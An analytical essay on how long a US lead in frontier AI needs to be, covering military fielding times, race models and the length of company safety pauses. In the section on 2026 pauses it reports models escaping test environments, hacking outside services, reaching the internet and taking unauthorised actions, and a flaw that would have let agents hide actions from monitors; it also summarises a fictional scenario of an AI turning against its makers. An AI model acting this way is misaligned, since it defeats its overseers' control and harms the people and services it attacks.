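Fielding time is the time from having a model to using it in working military or government systems. It includes approving the software's security, connecting it to the army's data, testing it and training the people who will depend on it. The effective lead is the lead in fielded capability:

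effective lead = model lead + adversary's fielding time − own fielding time

Suppose an American company finishes a model on 1 January 2027 and a Chinese company matches it on 1 August, seven months later. If each army needs one month to field its model, American forces have theirs on 1 February and Chinese forces on 1 September, so the effective lead is seven months, the same as the model lead. But if the American army needs 24 months and the Chinese army 12, Chinese forces have their model in August 2028 and American forces in January 2029. The United States is then five months behind in the field, although its companies are seven months ahead.

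The table gives the effective lead in months for other fielding times, always with a model lead of seven months.

| American fielding time | China needs 1 month | China needs 6 months | China needs 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 7 | 12 | 18 |
| 6 months | 2 | 7 | 13 |
| 12 months | −4 | 1 | 7 |
| 24 months | −16 | −11 | −5 |

Cutting a month from the leader's own fielding time helps as much as adding a month to the model lead. If the American army in the second case halved its fielding time to 12 months, it would go from 5 months behind to 7 months ahead. To get the same result from export controls, the United States would have to extend its model lead from 7 months to 19.

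The formula assumes that each army fields the model it started with. An army that has already built the system around the model may be able to swap in a newer one, and then only the time for the swap counts. Much of the disagreement about fielding times comes from confusing the time needed to build the system with the time needed to swap the model.

### Weeks or decades

Anthropic writes that a regime whose model gains a new skill in targeting, finding software flaws or coordinating swarms can field it in "weeks, not years". If that is true of both sides, their fielding times differ little, and the military lead depends almost entirely on the model lead. According to a footnote in ChinAI, Anthropic's source is a discussion of the war in Ukraine, where the cycle of developing and testing weapons has shrunk to weeks. Ding replies that AI in drones is overhyped and that armies must solve many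 problems before using it on a large scale.

Ukraine's army can send updated software to the front within weeks because it already has drones, workshops, trained operators and an enemy to test against every day. An army that still has to buy the drones and train the operators will take much longer. Much of the AI in Ukrainian drones is small image-recognition software that keeps a drone on its target after jamming cuts the operator's signal. Frontier models are far too large to run on a cheap drone, so a seven-month lead in those models may bring little advantage with this kind of weapon.

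Fast updates on both sides also shorten each advantage. If Ukraine fields better guidance software and Russia finds a countermeasure three weeks later, Ukraine's advantage lasts three weeks, however far ahead its programmers are.

The evidence for slow change comes from history. In *Engines of power*, Ding and Dafoe (2023) studied how electricity changed armed forces. They argue that general-purpose technologies affect militaries broadly but after a delay, and often indirectly, by first making the wider economy more productive. In Ding's account, electrification took decades and mainly affected communication, transport and logistics rather than weapons. Ding and Dafoe also expect armed forces that can draw on a strong civilian industry to gain the most, which would favour the United States for now.

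Anthropic and Ding are partly timing different things. An army can put one model to one use long before AI has changed how the whole army works. Fielding a model for hacking could take days, because the attackers only have to run it on their own computers. Fielding a drone swarm includes building the drones and their radio links. A planner therefore needs a separate fielding time for each capability rather than an average for "military AI".

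### The Pentagon's 30-day deadline

The Pentagon's target for fielding new models is close to Anthropic's "weeks". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Department of War, issued an AI strategy (Department of War, 2026) that orders officials to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release and makes suppliers' ability to meet this deadline a primary criterion for buying models. Hegseth also started seven projects, each due to give a first demonstration within six months. They include GenAI.mil, a website that gives three million staff access to commercial models, and AI agents for managing battles. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive the department's rules, and Hegseth considers moving too slowly riskier than "imperfect alignment". Defense One counted this as the Pentagon's third AI acceleration strategy in four years.

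ChatGPT's arrival on GenAI.mil was an early test of the 30-day deadline. In December 2025 officials said it would soon join Google's Gemini there. In June OpenAI promised it for early July (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says*). It arrived on 31 August (DefenseScoop, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). Staff got a version of GPT-5.4 and were promised GPT-5.6 soon. At least one GPT-5.6 model had been public since mid-July, so the Pentagon had probably missed the deadline, even though this was an easy case: a chat service for unclassified work such as filling out travel forms.

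Other software can take far longer. A program needs a security approval, called an "authority to operate", before it can run on a military network. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in the summer of 2026 that this can take up to two years and that models may be out of date before anyone can use them (Edwards 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). A Department of Defense task force (2024) had already warned that the security problems of generative AI change faster than the approval process. Stanley's office is now testing AI agents that write the compliance documents.

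The American fielding times in the two cases above were about thirty days and two years, a difference of 23 months. Going from a seven-month model lead to the top of Anthropic's range would add only 17 months.

Swapping the model in a system that already works seems to take months. After a dispute with Anthropic over limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon ordered its staff around the end of February to remove Claude from national security systems. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other companies' models by 10 September. Work on Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for commanding forces and combining intelligence, had moved "months ago". This information comes from Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, who had an interest in making the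 change look smooth. An upgrade from the same supplier might be quicker, since nobody would have to connect a new company's product.

Access to a model doesn't guarantee that people can do much with it. An official told Vincent that 20 minutes' work with Claude at home would take four hours on government systems, where the official could not connect a model to an inbox or build agents. Stanley counted more than 100,000 custom agents on GenAI.mil at the end of June, so this may not be everyone's experience. But if it is common, the date a model appears on the website is too early to mark the end of fielding.

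### Chinese adoption

China's fielding time is even less certain. Anthropic reports that the Chinese army is buying DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of uncrewed vehicles and to support cyberattacks. The Cipher Brief cites an analysis that found DeepSeek in the army's programme to modernise its health care. But it may be years after a purchase before a unit can fight with the model. Most of the supposedly AI-driven systems in the Pentagon's report on China still needed a lot of human input.

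Observers disagree about which country's military is quicker to field AI. The Cipher Brief claims that China can put its technology companies to work for its army "tomorrow", while the United States has to pass a bill first. Ding, in forthcoming research, finds that China lags well behind the United States in sharing technology, facilities and staff between the military and industry. Hegseth writes that America already leads its adversaries in integrating AI, but does not say by how much. Ding's evidence is the best of the three because it rests on a systematic comparison, but it doesn't give a fielding time in months, so planners have to try several values until someone produces an estimate. With an American fielding time of 12 months, the effective lead in the table runs from −4 to 7 months.

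### Why rivals adopt some innovations and fail to copy others

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz explained the spread of military innovations by their cost and how much an organisation must change to use them. Rivals quickly adopt innovations that are cheap and fit their habits. Few can afford expensive ones, and even rich armed forces can fail to adopt those that upset careers and chains of command. By this reasoning, a chatbot for staff officers should spread faster than software that takes decisions away from commanders, which should spread slowly, and perhaps more slowly in the army with more to lose from change.

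Horowitz applied the idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), which compares AI to electricity and the internal combustion engine. If armies can use commercial AI with little change, it will spread quickly and the first to adopt it will gain little. If they have to develop military AI separately, the first mover will keep its advantage for longer. In 2026 the American and Chinese armies are both buying commercial models, which fits the first case. Aaron Estes, a former defence official, told The Cipher Brief that the United States needs systems designed for war from the start, because an enemy will jam signals and feed the systems false information. If Estes is right, today's purchases are weak evidence of who will lead later.

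Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argued in the journal *International Security* in 2019 that modern weapons have become too complex to copy quickly, even for a country that has stolen the plans. Before the First World War, Germany needed less than three years to put its own version of Britain's new battleship, HMS *Dreadnought*, into service. China fielded its J-20 stealth fighter more than 11 years after the American F-22 entered service, despite extensive cyber-espionage, and Gilli and Gilli doubted that the J-20 was as good. Stolen files don't contain much of the necessary skill, because engineers acquire it only by building such machines.

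Stolen model parameters are much more useful to a thief than stolen plans for a stealth fighter such as the F-22. But the sensors, data links and procedures around a military model are more like the fighter, in that they are harder to copy. The United States could therefore lose its model lead overnight and still be years ahead in complete systems. It could also fall behind in those systems while it still had the better models.

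### When a lead becomes decisive

Some people hope for a lead large enough to give a decisive advantage, meaning a superiority so great that the other side can no longer resist or deter effectively. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that whether a lead is large enough depends on how long it is compared with the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. If the transition takes days, a leader who is a few months ahead will finish it before anyone else has started. If it takes decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time. If it takes months or a few years, Bostrom thought either outcome was possible.

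With a seven-month lead and a six-month transition, the leader finishes a month before the follower begins. If the transition takes five years, the same lead puts the leader only 12 percent of the way through when the follower begins.

The same idea works with any measure of capability that doubles at a steady rate. If it doubles every D months, a leader who is L months ahead scores higher by a factor of

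2^(L/D)

| Lead | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| 8 months | 4 | 2.2 |
| 12 months | 8 | 3.3 |
| 24 months | 64 | 11 |

Both doubling times are assumptions, though the 5.7 months that Lyptus found for hacking tasks lies between them. With the slower doubling, the leader would need to be 42 months ahead to have a 64-fold advantage. A target in months therefore goes out of date when the speed of AI progress changes. If AI-run research speeds up progress, the same number of months will contain more doublings.

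For an army, L should be the effective lead. In the case where American forces are five months behind in the field, a four-month doubling time gives a factor of 0.42. The American systems would score less than half as high as the Chinese ones, even though American companies would have the better models.

### Why the factor is not a ratio of military power

The measures that double regularly mostly record the length of the tasks a model can complete. If one side's model can work on a problem for 64 hours and its rival's can work for only one, that doesn't make the first side's military 64 times as strong.

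Most operations also contain steps that software can't speed up much. SecureWorld (2026) cites testimony to Congress that the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used GenAI.mil to write an order for an exercise in six weeks, when a larger staff would usually take six to nine months. Suppose an operation needs six months of planning and then six months to move troops and supplies. If AI cuts the planning to a quarter, the whole operation takes 7.5 months instead of 12. If AI cuts it to one sixty-fourth, the operation still takes about 6.1 months, which saves only six more weeks.

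Numbers can also make up for quality. The British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out in 1916 that when every unit can fire at every enemy unit, a force's strength is proportional to the quality of its units and to the square of their number. His equation implies that twice as many drones can match drones that are four times as good. Real battles don't follow the equation closely, but Chinese factories make most of the world's small civilian drones, so China might well find it easier to double the number of its drones than to quadruple their quality.

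The factor can also make a lead look too small. If one side's model can barely break into an air defence network and the other side's narrowly fails, a slight difference in ability could decide the first day of a war. Estes describes the opposite case, where both models are good enough for the task and the side that deploys faster and has better data gains the advantage. An analyst can't tell which case applies without specifying the task.

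RAND, a policy research institute, considers total computing power more important than a gap between two models, and its researchers' work on AI and national power doesn't propose a lead in months. RAND compares chips to factory equipment, since a country with few production lines can still make one excellent product, but not in large quantities. For an army, the product might be copies of a model that studies satellite pictures. Mazarr and Agachi (2025), in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, expect AI to become a new factor separating strong nations from weak ones, though perhaps more slowly than enthusiasts claim. Mazarr's later RAND paper, *A New Age of Nations* (2026), argues that success will also depend on how well a society copes with the shocks AI causes. If that is right, two countries with the same lead could get very different amounts of power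 from it.

### Nuclear weapons, factories and secrecy

To gain a decisive advantage over China, the United States would have to overcome its nuclear weapons. The Pentagon put China's stockpile in the low 600s in 2024. Suppose AI made American forces so good at finding missiles and shooting down warheads that each of 600 warheads had only a one in 1,000 chance of getting through. If those chances were independent, there would still be a 45 percent chance that at least one did. To be 95 percent sure of stopping them all, the defence would need a 99.991 percent chance of stopping each one, and nobody could test that before a war. China could build more warheads in the meantime, or sabotage the American programme before the defence was ready.

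Bostrom's argument could still hold despite this objection if AI became capable enough to find ways around nuclear deterrence that people haven't thought of. Nobody can rule that out, but a lead of 12 or 24 months is not evidence that AI would do this, and a planner can't calculate a response to an unknown weapon.

Production also limits the military value of a lead. The United States was the only country with the atomic bomb for four years, but by the historian David Alan Rosenberg's count it had just 9 bombs in mid-1946, 13 a year later and 50 in mid-1948. The monopoly didn't stop the Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin in June 1948. Production limits AI software less, because a country can run as many copies of a model as its chips allow. An attack on computer networks may need little more than the software and the chips, but a country with a better submarine design still has to build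 the submarine.

Secrecy makes it harder to deter with AI, because an advantage deters only adversaries who know about it. But if the leader demonstrates the advantage, they can start working on a countermeasure. Secrecy also keeps outsiders from checking how long AI systems take to field. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes Hegseth's promise that the Pentagon's AI office would define measures of deployment speed within 30 days and then report at least monthly. Those reports go to Hegseth's deputy and the technology chief. In the autumn the office became the Super Intelligence Office, after President Trump ordered agencies to use that term for AI, and its website now names only two of its leaders. Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that Pentagon spokespersons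 wouldn't say who runs Maven.

### What exercises and trials would have to show

Under Hegseth's strategy, exercises that make no serious use of AI have their budgets reviewed. More exercises will therefore produce data about AI, but the usual measures aren't enough to set a target for the lead. For example, the XVIII Airborne Corps wrote its order faster, but that doesn't show that the order was better or would have worked against an enemy.

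An exercise could support a number if it tested leads of different lengths. The organisers would give one side the current model and the other the best model from 6, 12 or 24 months earlier. Both sides would have the same forces and training, and would trade places halfway through. Suppose the side with the newer model won 52 percent of battles when it was 6 months ahead, 60 percent at 12 months and 80 percent at 24. A government that wanted to win four battles in five would then have a reason to ask for an effective lead of 24 months. If the side with the newer model won only half the battles at every interval, a lead of up to 24 months would give no advantage in that kind of fighting.

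Measuring such differences takes many battles. By the usual statistical standards, the organisers would need about 200 to distinguish a 60 percent success rate from even odds, but only about 20 to distinguish an 80 percent rate. An army can't stage 200 large exercises, but it can run 200 simulations, and one of Hegseth's seven projects is meant to improve simulations. Troops could then repeat a few of the battles in the field to check whether the simulations were realistic.

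The field trials would have to include jamming, because a newer model that wins only with a perfect connection might give little advantage in combat. According to The Cipher Brief, most military AI works only with an internet connection, which an enemy would quickly cut, and OpenAI's contract lets the Pentagon use its models only through the cloud. The Army began a project in March to develop AI for places with poor communications, but it is at an early stage.

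The trial would also need to give the losing side time to adapt and fight again. An advantage that disappears in the third round, as many have in Ukraine, would justify faster updates more than a longer lead. Even a well-run trial would not test deterrence, which depends on what Chinese leaders believe about American forces.

Finally, the Pentagon would have to measure how long it takes to field a model, from the day a company releases it to the day the last unit that needs it can use it in an operation. Suppose the exercises justified an effective lead of 12 months, and intelligence agencies estimated China's fielding time at 12 months. The United States would then need a model lead of 24 months if the Pentagon took 24 months to field a model, 12 months if it took 12, and one month if it met its own 30-day deadline.

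## The lead needed to spend time on safety

A developer that is ahead can spend some of its lead on caution. It can hold back a finished model for more testing, or pause training to repair its safeguards, and still be ahead when it continues. The lead it needs is the time S that the safety work adds, plus a margin m for error about the rival's position:

required lead = S + m

Suppose the safety work takes four months and the rival's released models are seven months behind. If the rival also has an unreleased model that is only four months behind, pausing to do the work uses up the whole lead. A leader that can't rule this out needs m to be three months, so its seven-month lead over the released models is just enough.

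How much time a lead allows for safety work depends on whether one American company pauses or all of them do. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A company that pauses alone could therefore lose its place to another American company within months. The companies can use the full lead over China only if they slow down together.

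Delaying a release uses up less lead than pausing training, because the developer can keep building on the model in private. It also slows Chinese companies that learn from released American models. In ChinaTalk's example, if such learning saves them six months and American companies hold their models back for six extra months, the gap might hardly change. A pause in training does shorten the lead, though perhaps by less than the length of the pause. By Gan's figures, a twelve-month pause would use up all of a six-month lead.

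### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much caution a leader would choose when several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

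Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

When all the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's choice depends on Δ, the gap between its capability and that of the second team. The second team can win only by cutting its safety to just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety, so winning is worth about s − Δ to it. Staying behind is worth s(1 − e), the chance that the leader's AI works multiplied by the value of a rival's success. Cutting corners pays if s − Δ is greater than s(1 − e), which is the same as s being greater than Δ/e. The leader therefore stops just short of provoking the second team and chooses

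s = Δ/e

or complete safety if the gap is at least as large as the enmity.

If the leader has capability 0.9, the second team has 0.7, and enmity is 0.8, the gap is 0.2. The leader's safety is then 0.25, and the chance of disaster is 75 percent. To win, the second team would have to cut its own safety to 0.05, and winning at that level would be worth 0.05 to it. Staying behind is worth the same amount (0.25 × 0.2), so it has no reason to try. Doubling the gap to 0.4 or halving the enmity would raise the leader's safety to 0.5.

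The model does not measure leads in months, but its gaps can be converted to months if we assume that complete safety slows a project by T months compared with taking no precautions. A lead of L months is then a gap of L/T, and complete safety requires a lead of e × T months, where e is the level of enmity. If T is 12 months and e is 0.8, the required lead is 9.6 months, and a seven-month lead leaves a 27 percent chance of disaster. At the maximum enmity of 1, the required lead equals the time that safety takes, as in L ≥ R. These values of T and e are illustrative, and nobody has measured either.

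The paper's formulas also give the average risk over all the capabilities the teams might have. The table shows the chance of disaster when µ is 1.

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.8 | 38% | 63% | 59% |
| Two teams, e = 0.4 | 0% | 52% | 35% |
| Five teams, e = 0.8 | 75% | 80% | 79% |

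More enmity makes every case worse, and here more teams do too. Surprisingly, teams are safest when they know nothing about their position. They then all choose the same moderate level of safety, while a leader that knows a rival is close behind cuts its precautions. But a leader that doesn't know it is ahead can't use that lead to be more careful. The public comparisons by CAISI and Epoch AI could therefore make a company more careful if its lead is long and more reckless if its lead is short.

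### Ding's doubt about larger leads

In a footnote to the ChinAI essay, Ding cites this paper while questioning whether a large American lead produces safer outcomes. Ding quotes its claim that adding teams raises the risk when capability is low, but that "at higher capability, the effect is reversed". This is true in the model when each team knows only its own capability. If µ is 5 and e is 0.5, the risk is 3.0 percent with two teams and 1.3 percent with five, because a weak team that has cut corners on safety is less likely to win against four others.

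However, the passage is about the number of teams, and a country can lengthen its lead without changing that number. When the teams know each other's capabilities, a larger gap makes the leader safer, up to complete safety.

The model better supports Ding's other argument, that tighter chip controls would undermine cooperation with China on safety. In the model, that would raise enmity, e. If the controls widened the gap from 0.2 to 0.3 and raised e from 0.4 to 0.6, the leader's safety would stay at 0.5. A longer lead increases the leader's safety only if it grows by a larger proportion than enmity does.

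### How long the pauses of 2026 lasted

Several companies interrupted their work for safety reasons in 2026, which gives some evidence about S. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI then paused some frontier training for two weeks, including some for its next model, Astra. In that time, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, it isolated its training systems, controlled their network access, expanded monitoring and strengthened alignment training, which teaches a model to behave as its developers intend. Smaller runs then continued, but a large run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its scores on practice tasks, restarted only on 28 August, more than five weeks after OpenAI disclosed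 the attack.

The work also took staff away from other projects. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the company had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security sprint, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

In September, another OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models for 11 days, resuming on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found unknown software flaws and faulty settings that let them move between systems and reach the internet, and the company repaired these before resuming.

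In the summer, Anthropic paused some training of unreleased models in its higher-risk environments for several weeks. The pause followed two incidents, one involving unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). In November, Anthropic put off pre-training its next model until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Amodei said the delay would last at least six weeks, was mainly meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of its parameters, and was not prompted by any incident.

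OpenAI also halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September, after its researchers raised safety concerns. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* gives no end date for Anthropic's delay, so it doesn't supply a figure for S. Holding back a release protects against only some dangers. The July attack began in a test environment, so longer checks before release would not have prevented it.

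The pauses whose lengths are known lasted from 11 days to six weeks or more. A lead of six to seven months would easily cover any of them, and even a lead of a few months over another American company might. But the pauses probably understate how much time safety work needs. OpenAI spent two weeks improving its security in the summer, and a model still reached the internet in September. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had repaired all the ones affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

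The companies may also have paused only for as long as they thought they could without losing too much ground to rivals. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports OpenAI as saying that its September pause did real harm to its competitive position, and that it often makes such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow similar standards. If a company ends a pause because a rival is close, the length of the pause shows how much lead the company had, but is little evidence of how long the work should have taken.

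A six-week pause also doesn't necessarily delay the next dangerous capability by six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that Anthropic's delay of pre-training will set dangerous capabilities back by only two or three days, because the rest of its research continues. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and thinks the group's model slightly understates the delay. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished pre-training one generation of models and would have spent the six weeks on later stages of training anyway. If either is right, Anthropic loses almost none of its lead. The delay still gives the company six weeks to secure its systems before the new run starts, but it gives alignment researchers only a few more days before models become dangerous.

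### An extra year or two

Repairing a training environment is a small part of safety. Ensuring that much more capable models will reliably do what people want is a research problem, and nobody knows how far it is from a solution. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, companies would use the time to improve alignment, operate more carefully, study what happens inside models and test them for longer.

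Amodei states the figure as a hope, without estimating how long any of these tasks would take. It matches the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic had already named as its target for the American lead, but that target did not come from a calculation of safety work either. Hospitals can count their unpatched machines, but estimating the time needed for safety work would require a list of problems, a test for when each is solved, and some record of how fast researchers are solving them.

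The essay allows a rough estimate of how much companies would have to slow down. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of misaligned AI agents could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. If that counts as a critical level, adding 12 to 24 months would mean reaching it in 18 to 36 months instead. Companies would have to work at between a fifth and a half of their present speed, a far greater slowdown than a single six-week delay to pre-training.

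An extra year is also longer than the lead of six to seven months. If American companies slowed down and Chinese ones did not, China would reach the critical level first. ChinaTalk thinks this is unlikely, because Chinese companies depend on American progress. It relies on the Institute for Progress, which estimates that the leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. That should give America a lead of about 13 months, but distillation cancels about half of it. If the slowdown left China with nothing to copy and the lead returned to the full 13 months, America would still be one month ahead after a 12-month delay, which leaves almost no room for error in estimating China's position. After a 24-month delay, America would be 11 months behind.

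Amodei wants to protect the lead during the slowdown by restricting chips, preventing theft and stopping distillation. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slower American progress would itself slow China. Both arguments make a one-year delay more plausible, but neither shows that one year is enough.

Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years, even if AI systems do much of the safety research, and that the American lead is "nowhere near that long". *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* makes the related point that the amount of time available still matters when AI systems do the research. If safety work does take many years, no lead under discussion would be long enough, and the time would have to come from an agreement with China. Lifland's estimate, like Amodei's, rests on judgement. The two disagree about whether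 existing methods, applied carefully, will keep working for much more capable systems, and a better measurement of China's lag would not settle that.

### A pause that depends on having a lead

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need, once committed the company to pause training if a model's capabilities exceeded the company's ability to control them. Anthropic withdrew that commitment in version 3.0 of the policy, in February 2026 (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Its reasoning starts with the case where one developer pauses while others continue.

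RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, makes a similar argument with numbers. Suppose AI goes well with 80 percent probability if Anthropic develops it quickly, and 60 percent if another company does. Anthropic stopping for good would then lower the odds of a good outcome. With the same figures, a temporary pause that raised Anthropic's own chance from 80 to 90 percent would improve the overall odds as long as the chance of a rival overtaking it during the pause was below one in three. A "significant lead" could mean a lead long enough to keep that chance below a third.

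This would at least give the condition a definite meaning, because "significant" doesn't specify a number of months. The right number depends on the work, since six weeks of security repairs and a year of alignment research need very different leads. If the condition requires a lead of more than a few months over other American companies, then by Amodei's account Anthropic will rarely meet it. Yet the company delayed its pre-training in November, so it evidently thinks it can take some precautions without a long lead.

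Another problem with the argument is that any company can make it. If OpenAI believes that its own chance is 80 percent and Anthropic's is 60, and Anthropic believes the reverse, each will refuse to pause unless it is well ahead, and only one of them can be well ahead.

### Whether the leader would use the time for safety

In the race model, the leader uses its whole lead for safety work because it gains nothing by finishing early. But real companies earn money from better models. Anthropic raised $81 billion by selling shares to the public in November, and its new shareholders presumably expect growth. So a company with a seven-month lead may prefer to extend it to nine months rather than use the time for safety work.

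In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that a leading company can encourage others to adopt better safety practices by setting an example, but accepts that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi replies that Anthropic's example also encourages others to race, which is a bad bargain if its safety practices are inadequate.

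*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published in 2025, illustrates the choice. An American company finds signs that its most advanced AI is working against it, while a Chinese rival is only about two months behind. The scenario has two endings, which start from this same lead. In one, the company's oversight committee votes to carry on, and the AI's successors eventually kill humanity. In the other, the committee votes to slow down, and the company replaces the AI with systems that people can monitor and keeps its lead. The scenario is not evidence that two months would be enough, and Lifland would now certainly deny that it would be.

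Commitments could make the careful choice more likely, but Anthropic's withdrawal of its pause commitment shows that a company can drop a promise when it becomes inconvenient. Outside evaluators would make it harder for a company to do this quietly. In September, Anthropic committed to giving evaluators such as METR ongoing access like its own employees have, and OpenAI followed. Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. According to thezvi, the evaluators have received less access than the companies promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

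Evaluators can report that a leader is using its lead to move faster rather than to work on safety, but they can't stop it. Amodei therefore wants the government to be able to block a training run or release that poses an unacceptable risk. Lifland agrees, but expects disputes over these decisions because the science of assessing the risks is immature.

A fixed waiting period would be easier to enforce. Amodei proposes that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve its future models. This would restrict the quickest way to extend a lead, and an evaluator could check compliance largely from the dates the company started using each model. Anthropic will try a 14-day period. Lifland estimates that if companies waited 14 days every time, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later and automation of nearly all office work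 about four weeks later. With waits of 60 to 90 days, the delays would be about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively.

If American companies waited and Chinese companies kept their pace, the longer period would use up two to five months of a six-to-seven-month lead. That would leave one to five months for other safety work and as a margin in case China is closer than it looks.

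## Choosing a number when a lead has costs

Nobody knows exactly how long the American lead will last or how long the work that needs it will take, so a government that sets a target has to allow for several values of each. Suppose, for illustration, that the lead could be 4, 7 or 14 months and the required lead 3, 9 or 18 months, and that all nine combinations are equally likely. A lead of 4 or 7 months is long enough only for a three-month task, while a lead of 14 months also covers a nine-month one. The lead is therefore long enough in four of the nine combinations, or 44 percent.

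The government can improve those odds by lengthening the lead or by responding faster.

| What the government does | Possible leads (months) | Possible response times (months) | Chance that the lead is long enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4, 7, 14 | 3, 9, 18 | 44% |
| Adds six months to the lead | 10, 13, 20 | 3, 9, 18 | 78% |
| Cuts response times by a third | 4, 7, 14 | 2, 6, 12 | 67% |
| Both | 10, 13, 20 | 2, 6, 12 | 89% |

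Six more months of lead help more here than a faster response, but the faster response may be the better purchase. Suppose a late response costs the country $90 billion in damage. Each combination in which the lead becomes long enough is then worth $10 billion, so the longer lead is worth $30 billion and the faster response $20 billion. If the longer lead costs $15 billion more than the faster response, the government should pay for the faster response. After that, six more months of lead are worth only $20 billion. Anyone who proposes a lead target should therefore also estimate the cost of a faster response.

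The calculation assumes that the length of the lead and the response time are independent. But very fast AI progress might both let China catch up sooner and let AI write fixes sooner. If the shortest lead always came with the shortest response time, the middle lead with the middle time, and the longest with the longest, the lead would be long enough in one case out of three. Six more months of lead would make it long enough in all three, but so would cutting response times by a third, so the longer lead would no longer be worth more than the faster response.

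Learning the response time would change the answer more than learning the length of the lead. If the government learned that the response would take 3 months, it could be certain that the lead was long enough, and if 18 months, that it was too short. Learning the length of the lead would only move the chance that it was long enough to 33 percent (for 4 or 7 months) or 67 percent (for 14). The response time is also easier to find out, because American officials can ask American hospitals.

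### How a rival may react

The six extra months might not all last. If China reacted to tighter controls by winning back two of them, the chance of success would be 67 percent, the same as with the faster response.

China could respond to an American push for a lead by investing more. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find that China does not obviously talk or behave as if it were racing to build superintelligence, at least in public. They warn that it may feel compelled to start if Americans keep insisting that a race is under way. But Chinese leaders set their goal of leading the world in AI back in 2017, so American policy can't be the only reason for their spending.

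China could also make its own chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that Chinese companies had ordered few Nvidia H200 chips because they were trying to develop their own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent thought the companies were probably many years behind.

Copying is quicker. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, repeats the White House's claim that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand, using data distilled from American models. He concludes that China is becoming more reliant on American technology. He also mentions that K3 often identifies itself as Claude, but this is weaker evidence of distillation, since a model could learn this from public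 internet text.

A longer lead makes theft more tempting. A follower 14 months behind saves 14 months by stealing the best American model, while one four months behind saves only four. A government that lengthens the lead should therefore expect more attempts at theft and has to budget for better security.

### Sabotage

A rival that can't catch up might try to stop the leader instead. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes this argument, and *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restates and defends it.

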